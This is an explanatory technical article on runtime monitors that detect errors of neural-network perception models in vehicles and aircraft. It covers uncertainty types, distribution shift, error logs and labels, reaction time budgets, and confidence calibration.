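# Monitoring a Machine-Learning Perception Model at Runtime to Detect Its Errors

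## Why a trained perception model makes errors and what a runtime monitor does

A perception component turns an automated system's sensor data into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian, here" or "runway, straight ahead". In cars, aircraft and robots, this component is now usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on labelled examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. These networks are useful but still sometimes wrong. In testing, an engineer can compare each output with the ground truth, the correct answer for that input, but in operation the ground truth is not available. A runtime monitor runs beside the model and assesses whether the rest of the system can rely on the current output. If it assesses the output as unreliable, it raises an alarm, and the system can then slow down, turn to another sensor or hand control to a person.

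Engineers add monitors because training and testing cannot remove all of a model's errors. The causes of the remaining errors matter when building a monitor, because the cause of an error largely determines what signs it leaves.

### From the camera to a bounding box

A car might have a forward-facing camera and a pedestrian detector that processes 10 images, or frames, per second, the rate in a driving example from *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023). The camera turns incoming light into a grid of numbers. Software may clean up this grid, for instance by reducing noise, before passing it to the detector's neural network. The network usually marks the same person several times, so a last step removes the duplicates by keeping only the strongest of any overlapping detections.

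The network is a chain of functions called layers. For an image x and L layers, the output is f_L(… f_2(f_1(x)) …). Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. In the simplest design, each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a fixed function to the result, commonly one that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on labelled images agree with the labels, and the weights are fixed afterward. The numbers that the units compute for a particular image are their activations. The activations of the hidden layers, those between image and output, make up the model's internal state for that frame. A layer with a thousand units produces a thousand numbers ten times a second, and a monitor can read them as easily as it can read the output.

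The detector outputs a list. Each entry has a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the supposed pedestrian, and a confidence score between 0 and 1 that the model assigns. The detector drops every entry whose score is below a threshold, and the planning and braking software receives only the rest. In a test, an entry usually counts as correct if its box overlaps enough with a box that a human annotator drew. A common criterion is that the area the two boxes share must be at least half of the area they cover together. A real pedestrian without a matching entry is a missed object, and an entry without a matching pedestrian is a false detection. A detector can also get an object's class or size wrong, but misses and false detections are enough to show how errors arise.

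### How uncertainty becomes a wrong output

Suppose that 40 out of every 100 blurred shapes of a certain kind are people, and a detector correctly gives each shape a score of 0.4. The braking software needs a list of pedestrians, not probabilities, so a threshold must determine which shapes are reported. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector drops all 100 shapes and misses 40 people. With a threshold of 0.3, it keeps all 100 and reports 60 pedestrians who are not there. No threshold results in fewer than 40 errors, even though the scores are correct.

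The designer can still choose which kind of error the detector makes. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), the designer sets λ, the number of false detections worth accepting to avoid one missed object. If a box has probability p of being real, the expected loss is λp for dropping it and 1 − p for keeping it, so the detector should keep the box whenever p is at least 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 4 the threshold is 0.2, and the detector keeps all 100 shapes. That may well be better for a car, but it only replaces 40 misses with 60 false detections.

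Uncertainty that comes from ambiguity or noise in the data is usually called aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a dark upright shape in the distance at dusk, half hidden by a parked van, might be a person or a post. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) shows similar images from EuroCity Persons, a large collection of European street scenes. In the most ambiguous ones, nobody can tell from the single image whether the shape is a person. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that human annotators disagree about pedestrians who are far away, in poor light, or in crowds where people hide one another. The definition of a label can also create ambiguity. If the labelling guide counts anyone with a foot on the ground as a pedestrian and everyone else on a bicycle as a rider, then a person on a bicycle whose feet are hidden could be either, however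 sharp the image is.

More training data of the same kind does not help here. A million further smudges would only establish more exactly that 40 in 100 of them are people. Such images can even do some harm in training. When Schwirten and colleagues removed the most ambiguous instances from the training set, their detector produced fewer false detections at the price of a small rise in misses, and its overall miss rate improved except on heavily hidden pedestrians. (They estimated the ambiguity of each instance with a model rather than by asking many annotators, so the exact cut-off deserves no great weight.)

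*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both sorts of uncertainty, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For street scenes, Schwirten and colleagues mention doing this by following a shape through a sequence of images. A pedestrian who is barely visible behind a van in one frame may be in plain view two seconds later. So a system that sees twenty frames, or that also has a radar, may be able to remove uncertainty that no amount of training removes for a detector that sees one frame. This is a good part of the case for monitors, since a monitor can use evidence that the model did not use.

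The other classical category is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. For example, a human onlooker would immediately recognize a wheelchair user crossing the road under a large umbrella in bright daylight. But if the training set contained nobody who looked like that, training never adjusted the detector's weights for such a case, and its output depends on how its learned features happen to extend to it. The threshold then turns that output into a yes or a no, as it does with the smudge.

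Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, brought the distinction into computer vision and measured how the two kinds of uncertainty respond to data. They trained a network to estimate the distance of every pixel in a photograph, using a quarter of a training set, then half, then all of it. The estimated epistemic uncertainty fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric uncertainty barely changed, at 0.51, 0.52 and 0.49. When they tested the network trained on the full set of outdoor scenes on indoor photographs, epistemic uncertainty rose to 4.87 and aleatoric uncertainty did not rise. The datasets were small (400 training images in the full set) and the figures come from one approximate method, but the pattern fits the definitions.

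Collecting more data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a simple example. A coin, tossed once before any data is collected, fixes the correct answer for all inputs of kind B and has no bearing on the answers for kind A. A training set of only kind A, however large, leaves the odds for kind B at fifty-fifty, while a single labelled example of kind B settles the answer. Similarly, another thousand hours of film without a wheelchair user give the detector no information about wheelchair users. Young also shows that when kind B is present but rare, the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to its share. If one frame in 100,000 shows the missing case, then 10,000 additional frames will most probably contain none. More data closes a gap in training if it includes the missing cases, and to collect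 those, someone must first know that the gap exists.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are less clearly defined than this account may suggest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds several conflicting definitions of each in Kendall and Gal's paper. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss is not a matter of chance for someone who knows the coin's full physical state, so the classification depends on what one has decided to model. For someone building a monitor, it is probably best to treat the distinction as a practical question of whether more training examples would have prevented a given error or only another look at the scene would have.

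The third source of error is distribution shift, a change in conditions between training and operation. For example, a detector trained only on daytime images may have to detect the same kind of pedestrians at the same crossing at night, with glare from oncoming headlights. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) follows the literature in separating shifts in the form of the data, such as weather, lighting or a new camera, from shifts in content, such as a class of object that did not exist in the training set. Shift and epistemic uncertainty can both describe the same error, since shift is the difference between the world and the training set, and epistemic uncertainty is the model's resulting lack of knowledge. Shift still deserves separate treatment because it affects a whole drive, whereas a gap in the training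 data affects only occasional frames.

In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) took a detector trained on the daytime part of EuroCity Persons and tested it on the day and night parts. It missed 14% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night, averaged over nine threshold settings that range from one false detection per hundred images to one per image. Further training on 4,000 real night images lowered the night figure to 14%. Data from the missing condition thus repaired the damage done by the shift, but the miss rate remained well above zero. The remaining error is not all aleatoric, since a better model might find some of these people, but much of it involves small or largely hidden pedestrians. For pedestrians of reasonable size and visibility, the day-trained detector missed 4% by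 day and 11% at night, and training on the night images lowered the night figure to 7%.

A detector trained and tested on daytime images from the same collection faced almost no distribution shift, but it still missed one in seven pedestrians across the full range of sizes. These are in-distribution errors, wrong outputs on inputs that resemble the training data, and a monitor that looks only for unusual inputs will tend to miss them.

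Real accidents do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. Kendall and Gal open their paper with the first death involving an assisted driving system, in May 2016, when the perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. The error looks aleatoric because white against white is ambiguous, but it could also be epistemic, because a trailer across the lane may have been rare in the training data. A dirty lens, a failing sensor or a memory fault in the processor can also corrupt an output. Cheng and colleagues leave hardware faults to established safety engineering, such as the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262.

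### What a good test score leaves open

Suppose the detector got 98% of frames right in testing. An hour of driving at 10 frames per second contains 36,000 frames. At the same accuracy, the detector would still get 720 of them wrong, an average of one every five seconds.

Errors are not independent across frames. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so whatever defeats the detector in one is normally still present a tenth of a second later. Taylor and colleagues add that weather persists for minutes. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, a survey by Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), cites earlier work on automated driving which argues that vision failures are not random and cluster in heavy traffic, at complex intersections, and in bad weather or light. If errors were independent, this error rate might be tolerable. The chance of ten wrong frames in succession,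 a full second without usable output, would be 0.02 to the tenth power, or about one in 10^17, and the system could simply disregard any single odd frame. But the same 720 wrong frames could also occur as 36 spells of two seconds each, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres in each spell. That would be more dangerous than 720 scattered errors, although the test score would be the same.

An average error rate also hides differences between conditions. If the test set has nine daytime frames for every night frame, and the model gets 1% of the daytime frames and 11% of the night frames wrong, the total error rate is again 2%. But someone who drives only at night gets 3,960 wrong frames an hour, not 720. The 2% applies only to the mix of conditions in the test set. Rahman and colleagues observe that one large dataset is usually split into a training part and a test part, so both have the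 same distribution and the test cannot measure how the model performs outside it.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 images from clear days and tested them without adaptation in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For persons, the standard accuracy score fell by roughly 9 to 13% in fog and by 35 to 49% at night. One mid-sized detector found 54% of the people in clear daytime images and 32% at night, but 74% of its reported detections were correct by day and 78% at night. Checking only the reported boxes would not have revealed the problem, because the loss consisted almost entirely of people the detector missed. The clear and adverse images came from two different collections, so differences in cameras and labelling may account for part of the drop. George and colleagues used a single collection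 for that reason and found a gap in the same direction.

Even a threshold with a mathematical guarantee can fail when conditions change. Taylor and colleagues used conformal risk control, which uses labelled calibration images to choose a threshold that keeps the expected share of missed objects within a set limit. The guarantee assumes that the images seen in operation and the calibration images are interchangeable, as if drawn at random from the same pool. They set the limit at 20% and calibrated on clear days, but at night the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects. Calibrating separately for night brought the share back to 20%, but required thresholds so low that the detector produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. Separate calibration also requires the car to recognise which condition it is in, and when Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera alone, they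 could not isolate fog.

The ground truth used to count errors is also incomplete. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators recheck four widely used datasets, with at least eleven people judging each object. The original labels had missed 11.1% of the visible objects in Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes, and 41.5% in KITTI, another driving dataset, although the KITTI figure includes objects in regions that the original annotators had deliberately left out. After the relabelling, 3.8% of objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI were still missing. The ranking of detectors hardly changed, which is reassuring for anyone comparing models. Missing labels are a bigger problem for measuring how often a given model is wrong, because a detector that misses the same object as the annotator gets no penalty, while one that finds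 it is marked as making a false detection.

### Judging an output without the right answer

Monitoring is an old technique. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a runtime monitor as something that periodically evaluates a system's execution and raises an alert at undesirable behaviour. Monitoring a boiler is straightforward because the monitor only has to read the pressure, compare it with a limit and shut off the burner if the pressure is too high. Cheng and colleagues explain why perception is different. In many systems the measured state serves as the ground truth, so the monitor can check directly whether a requirement holds. A monitor for the pedestrian detector would have to determine whether a pedestrian is present, which is the detector's own task. If some other mechanism could do this reliably and in time, it would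 make sense to use that mechanism instead of the detector.

A monitor of a perception model therefore has to infer errors from signals that tend to accompany them, because it cannot observe the errors directly. It can raise an alarm on a correct output or miss a wrong one, and no refinement of the method can eliminate these mistakes, because the information needed to decide each case is missing. A monitor can still give a better estimate for the current frame than the test average does. The 2% error rate from the test applies equally to every frame, whereas a useful monitor divides the frames into a large group in which far fewer than 2% are wrong and a small group in which far more are, while the car still has time to react.

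Testing before release differs from runtime monitoring in that it uses labels and assesses the model on frames in general. Dario and colleagues class monitors as fault-tolerance mechanisms, which are designed to keep a component's occasional failures from spreading, and present them as a safeguard in addition to verification before release. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) likewise requires systems to monitor a model's outputs and internal states in operation.

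Runtime monitoring also differs from offline analysis of fleet data, although both deal with real driving after the model is finished. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, evaluates a traffic-sign pipeline offline on more than 2,500 hours of recorded driving and reports that it missed 0.49% of the signs in a hand-verified set. Offline analysis has labels, no time limit, and access to later frames that can show what an earlier one contained. It can find gaps in the training data and supply examples to fill them, but it comes too late to prevent harm during the recorded drive.

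The pipeline missed 0.17% of signs at night and 0.67% by day, and it did better in heavy snow than in clear weather. The night figure is a lower bound, because the people who checked the recordings also had trouble seeing distant signs in the dark. Still, a lower miss rate at night is plausible, since signs are designed to reflect headlights. By contrast, George and colleagues and Mahin and colleagues both found that darkness makes pedestrians harder to detect. A monitor that raised an alarm after sunset would therefore be of some use with a pedestrian detector but worse than useless with this sign detector. Which inputs are hard depends on the particular model and task, and a designer cannot infer this from what looks hard to a person.

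For the same reason, a model may handle inputs unlike its training data and fail on inputs that resemble it closely, a point Dario and colleagues stress. They therefore distinguish three kinds of monitor. The first checks whether the system is within its operational design domain, the conditions its designers intended it for. The second checks whether the input resembles the training data. The third looks for signs that the model itself is failing. This third kind is the most direct way to detect errors, and the signs it uses come from two sources.

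One place a monitor can look for signs of error is the model's output. A confidence score just above the threshold is a weak sign, since neural networks are often confidently wrong. Other signs are a box that would make the pedestrian four metres tall, or a pedestrian who is present in one frame, absent in the next and back in the third. Cheng and colleagues list three ways to check outputs that work for any perception software, with or without a neural network: comparing them with another sensor, with general knowledge of the world, and with the output of earlier frames. This type of monitor doesn't need access to the inside of the model, which helps when a supplier provides the detector as a sealed product.

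A monitor can also examine the network's internal state. The activations for the current frame may differ from all those that occurred in training, or they may resemble those that accompanied known errors in testing. This matters most for missed objects. Taylor and colleagues write that a miss "leaves no trace at run time", which is true of the list of detections, since it has no box or score for the missed object. The claim is probably too strong for the network's internal state, because the hidden layers can respond to the figure beside the van even when no detection of it passes the threshold. Rahman and colleagues describe work that examines the detector's features at particular locations in the image to find where it may have missed an object.

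## Specifying which errors the monitor must catch and how soon

A designer who tries to catch errors in general cannot choose signals for the monitor or judge later whether it works. In the University of York's AMLAS guidance, Hawkins and colleagues address this in the sixth and last stage, when engineers install the finished model in the car or aircraft. Because uncertainty can lead to erroneous outputs, they require the system to monitor the model's outputs and internal states, and engineers to document the errors in an erroneous behaviour log.

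### The erroneous behaviour log

The log describes the wrong outputs that engineers expect from the model and the internal states that go with them. It also covers faulty inputs, which can come from noise in other components, a complex environment or an attacker. Engineers use the log to decide how to respond to each kind of error before the system is in use, so most entries are predictions. The predictions are based on the developers' internal tests, verification with data not used in training, and tests of the complete system.

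*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) includes such a log for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, a camera-based detector decides whether the object is a pedestrian. In verification, the detector missed 165 of 1,031 partly hidden pedestrians (16%). Its misses among the roughly 87,000 pedestrians within 50 m also totaled 165, which suggests that nearly all of those misses involved partly hidden pedestrians. SMIRK also missed 24% of children more than 80 m away, compared with 0.6% of nearer children.

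SMIRK's own monitor is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and tends to reproduce unfamiliar inputs badly. The log also records that the monitor could not reliably tell a cylinder from a pedestrian at close range, probably because few training images showed anything so near. The team switched it off for objects closer than 10 m.

For a car with a forward-facing camera and a detector running at 10 frames per second, three entries might read as follows:

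1. Missed object. The detector reports no box for a pedestrian partly hidden by a parked vehicle, usually for several frames in a row. Source of the prediction: verification results on partly hidden pedestrians. Possible signs: a radar return without a matching box, or activations like those that accompanied known misses. Response: brake.
2. False detection. The detector reports a traffic cone as a pedestrian. Source: internal tests with cones and other simple shapes. Possible signs: a box too short for a person at that distance, or activations unlike those of correct detections. Response: hold back full braking until a second sensor confirms a person.
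3. Brief dropout. The box of a pedestrian whom the system is already tracking disappears for one or two frames and returns. Source: test drives with the complete system. Possible sign: the interrupted track. Response: assume that the pedestrian is still there for up to three frames, then treat the case as a missed object.

The last entry follows an example in AMLAS, in which the system can ignore a short gap in detections of a person because people do not vanish from the real world.

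A log of this kind contains only errors that someone found in testing or thought of, so new errors have to be added after release. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, mention a prostate cancer system whose clinical use revealed a hazard its designers had not identified. The model classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue.

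That paper is the journal version of AMLAS, and it reorganises the last stage. It replaces the erroneous behaviour log with a log of deployment assumptions, such as the type of sensor, the software libraries and the inputs the model is likely to meet. It still calls for continuous evaluation of the component against its safety requirements in operation. A team that cites AMLAS should therefore say which version it followed. The erroneous behaviour log in the 2021 version is probably more useful for building an error monitor, because a list of assumptions shows when the model has left its intended conditions but gives little information about how it fails within them.

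### Bad conditions, unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The two kinds of log reflect different targets for a monitor. Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitor, each corresponding to a set of inputs: the operational design domain, the training distribution or the model scope. The model scope contains the inputs on which this particular model is correct.

Suppose a car's detector is meant for daylight only, as in another AMLAS example. After dusk, the car is outside its operational design domain. A light sensor can detect this without using the detector's output. The car can then hand control back to the driver, even though the detector may still be finding every pedestrian under the street lamps.

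Suppose somebody in a bear costume crosses the road at noon. The conditions are the intended ones, but the input is out-of-distribution because the training set contained no bears on two legs. The detector might still find the figure by its upright shape and gait. By contrast, an adult in a grey coat, half hidden by a van at noon, is a familiar sight within the intended conditions. If the detector misses this person, the image is outside the model scope, but checking the light level or the image's novelty would have given no warning.

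The difference also shows when the manufacturer installs a new version of the detector. Dusk is still too dark, and the bear is still unfamiliar unless the new training set includes such costumes. But the new version may detect the adult behind the van and miss someone the old one detected. A monitor that detects this model's errors therefore needs new failure data, and perhaps refitting, with every model update.

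Dario and colleagues assign every monitor that reads the model's outputs or internal states to the last target, wrong outputs, because these signals mix information about the input with information about how the model processed it. An odd pattern of activations can come from an odd image or from the model's mishandling of an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two. A test can establish whether the output was wrong, so they argue that such monitors should be judged against the correctness of the output. By that standard, an alarm on the bear is a false alarm if the model found the bear, though it would count as a success for a novelty detector.

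Many published techniques that read a model's activations are called "out-of-distribution detection". A high score for separating familiar from unfamiliar images does not show what share of the perception model's errors such a technique would catch.

The sets are less clear-cut in practice than in their definitions. Dario and colleagues place the training distribution inside the operational design domain, but only 64% of the training images for their runway detector met the domain's conditions, and they removed the rest. They also call the model scope purely theoretical, because nobody can check the model's output on every possible image. Even on a labelled image, whether the model succeeded depends on what the designer counts as an error.

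### Turning "error" into a label

To fit or test an error monitor, engineers run the detector on images with known ground truth and label each result as right or wrong. A monitor fitted to these failure labels learns to predict them, whether or not they match what is dangerous on the road.

The natural way to choose which errors the monitor must catch is to start from the hazards they cause. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK, failing to brake for a pedestrian and "ghost braking" when no pedestrian is there. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but can do almost nothing about the car braking suddenly. A monitor aimed at one hazard can worsen the other. SMIRK's autoencoder reduced false detections within 50 m from 178 to 21, but it also rejected correct detections, which raised the number of missed pedestrians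 from 165 to 2,927. That still met the project's limit of 7% misses, but counting only false detections would have hidden the increase.

Dario and colleagues count an image as wrong if it contains any missed object or false detection. This is simple, but an alarm from a monitor trained on these labels does not indicate whether the car should brake or refrain from braking. Using a separate label for each hazard avoids this problem.

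*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) fully specifies its label for missed objects. The object detector uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. A frame counts as an error if a real road user in the corridor ahead, up to 50 m away and 5.5 m to either side, has no detection of the same class within 3 m. The eight classes range from cars and trailers to bicycles and pedestrians. Each part of this definition affects what the monitor learns. Under this definition, 15% of the test frames were errors.

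The choice of classes determines which misclassifications count as errors. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) merges pedestrians, cyclists and riders into one class, "People", so labelling a cyclist as a pedestrian is not an error. With separate classes, the same output counts as a missed cyclist, and the monitor learns to flag it. Separate classes make sense if the planning software is designed to treat cyclists as faster than pedestrians, but they only add alarms if the car brakes the same way for both.

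The region determines which misses dominate the labels. Of the 4,329 children SMIRK missed in verification, 4,035 were more than 80 m away and outside its operational design domain. A monitor fitted to all these misses would mostly learn to recognise tiny, distant figures. But a region that is too narrow is also risky. A child who starts 7 m to the side and runs at 3 m/s reaches the path of a two-metre-wide car in about two seconds, yet the corridor used by Yatbaz and colleagues would initially leave that child out of the label.

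The effects of the matching rule are easier to overlook. For camera images, the usual measure is the overlap ratio, which is the area shared by the detected and true boxes divided by their combined area. If the detected box is the right size but shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, the ratio is (1 − s)/(1 + s). A threshold of 0.5 therefore tolerates a shift of one third of the width, and the stricter threshold of 0.7, which Dario and colleagues chose for aircraft landing, tolerates about 18%. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, these shifts are about 17 cm and 9 cm, and either would matter little for a car's braking. For a distant child only six pixels wide in the image, the same shifts are about two pixels and one pixel.

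A detected pedestrian can count as a false detection if the detector draws the box too inaccurately, a result that Borg and colleagues say newcomers find baffling. After the autoencoder's check, 533 false detections remained in SMIRK's verification data. Of these, 512 were detections of children, nearly all more than 80 m away, with inaccurate boxes. Braking for a child is not ghost braking, but a monitor fitted to these labels would learn to flag correct warnings about distant children as errors.

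A lenient rule can instead overlook dangerous errors. The three-metre limit used by Yatbaz and colleagues is about the width of a traffic lane, so a pedestrian in the car's path can count as found even if the detector places that person on the pavement. They acknowledge that their label does not distinguish a complete omission from a badly placed detection. They also accept any detection with a score above 0.1. If a car's planning software ignored scores below 0.5, it would ignore a pedestrian detected with a score of 0.3, even though the label would count that pedestrian as found.

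The labels that mark the model's outputs as correct or wrong should follow from the safety requirement. In an AMLAS example, the requirement to identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 m ahead becomes a rule that no box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box around the whole person. A box that encloses this smallest box and is 10% larger in both width and height has an overlap ratio with it of 1/1.21, or 0.83. Labels that accept any overlap ratio above 0.5 would therefore pass many boxes that violate the requirement.

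### One frame, one object or several frames

Earlier monitors often learned from a frame's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score averaged over the classes. Keser and Knoll argue that this average can hide a missed object. Suppose a detector finds all nine cars in a frame but only one of two pedestrians, with no false detections. It scores 1.0 for vehicles and 0.5 for people. The mean of 0.75 may well pass as acceptable, even though the car running the detector is about to hit the missed pedestrian. They instead label the whole frame an error if even one object has no matching detection.

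If a frame counts as an error whenever the detector misses at least one object, crowded frames are more likely to be errors. For a detector that misses each object independently with a probability of 5%, a frame with one object is an error 5% of the time and a frame with ten objects 40% of the time. A monitor can then score well by recognising busy streets, without any information about which objects the detector handles badly. Yatbaz and colleagues found that low detector confidence predicted error frames worse than chance. This is probably because error frames contain more objects and therefore have a higher maximum confidence score.

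Labels for single objects avoid this and let the system respond to a particular place. False detections are easy to label because each reported box is either right or wrong. A missed object has no box, so its label must attach to a location, such as a cell in a grid laid over the road ahead.

A label can also cover several frames. SMIRK requires that in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector miss a pedestrian within 80 m in no more than one frame. A monitor trained on such a label would learn to ignore single dropouts and flag persistent misses. In reporting the results, however, Borg and colleagues allow violations in 3% of sequences, although the requirement implies a limit of 1%. With the autoencoder in place, they observed violations in 2.3% of sequences, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

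A detector tends to make fewer errors on images it was trained on, so Keser and Knoll train the detector on one part of the data, fit the monitor to its errors on a second part and test the monitor on a third. Missing annotations distort the error labels used to train the monitor, just as they distort test scores. If the annotator and the detector both overlook a pedestrian, the monitor is trained not to raise an alarm for that miss. Keser and Knoll suggest that some of their monitor's false alarms point to gaps in the annotations. In the two examples they show, though, the detector had found the unlabelled vehicles and bicycle, so the monitor had no miss to catch.

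### The time budget

An alarm is useful only while the car can still act on it. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a stationary pedestrian 40 m ahead needs v²/(2a) = 13.9²/12, or about 16 m, to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². At constant speed, it covers the other 24 m in about 1.7 seconds. At 10 frames per second, that leaves 17 frames for detection, alarm and reaction together.

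The available time starts when the pedestrian comes into view, even if the monitor needs several frames to notice a problem. Suppose the detector and the monitor need 0.1 s to process a frame, the alarm rule waits for five frames, and the brakes take 0.3 s to build up force. That uses 0.9 s and leaves 0.8 s in reserve. Handing control to a driver who needs 1.5 s to react would not work for this pedestrian, because it would leave only 0.2 s, or two frames, for everything else.

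The available time is d/v − v/(2a) for a distance d, a speed v and a braking rate a. With the pedestrian at 40 m, this is 4.1 s at 30 km/h but only 0.4 s at 70 km/h. SMIRK defines its region by time instead of distance, so the available time varies less with speed. With four seconds to collision and the same braking rate, it is 2.8 s at 50 km/h and 2.4 s at 70 km/h.

Sometimes even immediate detection is too late. In one SMIRK test, a pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s², the car would need 21 m to stop, so it would have hit even a pedestrian standing still. SMIRK braked at the first possible frame and still hit the pedestrian at almost full speed. No monitor can prevent such a collision once the pedestrian appears. The only remedy is to drive more slowly where someone might step out.

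The choice of response also changes how long the monitor has to detect an error. A designer may prefer gentle braking, at 3 m/s², to make each false alarm less disruptive. From 50 km/h the car then needs 32 m to stop, which cuts the monitor's time from 1.7 s to 0.6 s, or from 17 frames to about six.

A monitor can gain time by predicting errors before they occur. Yatbaz and colleagues trained versions of their monitor to predict a miss up to 2.5 s ahead. They measured the AUROC, the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen error frame as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.69 for the current frame, 0.69 at 1.5 s ahead and 0.67 at 2.5 s ahead. The drop is small, but all three values are modest. They also caution that persistent errors may contribute to the result, since an object that the detector misses now may well still be missed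 1.5 s later. A monitor that detects only current misses would then appear to predict future ones.

### What to write down for each condition

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, lists what designers should specify for each condition they monitor. The list comprises the assumption, the signal and its update rate, the decision rule, the response and its deadline, and the party responsible for confirming or resolving the event. For the car at 50 km/h, two such records might look like this, with illustrative values:

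| Item | Daylight | Missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | There is enough light for the detector | The detector reports every pedestrian in the corridor ahead |
| Signal | Light sensor | Detector activations and radar returns |
| Update rate | Once per second | 10 times per second |
| Decision rule | Light below the limit for 5 s | Monitor score above the threshold in three of five frames |
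| Response | Hand control to the driver; slow to a stop if the driver does not take over | Brake at 6 m/s² |
| Deadline | Handover complete within 10 s | Full braking within 1.7 s of a pedestrian appearing at 40 m |
| Responsible party | Driver | Braking controller |

The monitor must update often enough to meet the deadline. One reading per second is enough in the dusk case, but in the pedestrian case it would allow only one or two readings before the deadline, too few for a rule that needs three. The survey also notes that monitors can fail, for example through stale data or a wrong threshold, so each record should state what the car does when the signal stops arriving.

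## Using the model's own confidence and uncertainty estimates

A detector already gives a confidence score for every box it reports, so a monitor that uses those scores adds almost no computation. It might raise an alarm for a pedestrian reported at 0.55 and accept one reported at 0.98. Such a rule catches only the errors that the detector reports with low confidence. Most of the evidence on how models score their errors comes from image classifiers, which assign a single class to a whole image, and it only partly applies to detectors.

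### The softmax score

The last layer of a classifier computes one number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the K logits z_1, …, z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

With a logit of 2 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "background", the score for "pedestrian" is 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. Raising the first logit to 4 gives 0.98. For two classes the formula reduces to 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference between the logits. Many detectors apply this function separately to each class.

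*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed what is still the standard monitor of this kind, which raises an alarm when the model's largest softmax probability falls below a threshold. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on small photographs in 10 classes and 0.87 on similar photographs in 100 classes.

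However, the scores were poor estimates of the probability of being correct. The digit classifier's wrong answers had an average confidence of 86%, and when Hendrycks and Gimpel fed it random noise, its average confidence was 91%. They attribute this to the exponential function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. The monitor still worked because correct answers usually had even higher scores. A confidence score can therefore be useful for ranking outputs even when it is misleading as a probability.

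A monitor with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when errors are rare. The classifier that sorted photographs into 10 classes got 5% of its answers wrong, and its monitor had an AUROC of 0.93. Averaged over the possible detection rates, only about 43% of the answers the monitor flagged were errors.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match the share of its outputs that are correct. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians with a confidence of 0.9, and 800 of them are real. If it were calibrated, about 900 would be real, so it is overconfident by 0.1. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of outputs with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If the same detector also reports 1,000 pedestrians at 0.6 and 600 are real, that group has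 no gap, and the expected calibration error is 0.05.

Calibration matters wherever software uses the score as a probability. A rule meant to keep only boxes with at least a 20% chance of being real will keep some it should discard if boxes with a score of 0.2 are real only 10% of the time. But calibration is not enough for deciding which outputs should raise an alarm. A detector that gave every box a score of 0.8 and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help find the wrong 20%.

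The same idea applies to positions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that estimates the positions of points such as runway corners, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve and the estimates are calibrated, the true coordinate lies within one standard deviation of the estimate about 68% of the time. The paper reports that the estimates were well calibrated, though slightly overconfident, on ordinary images. This is necessary for an error monitor but not sufficient, because the monitor also has to work on unusual images.

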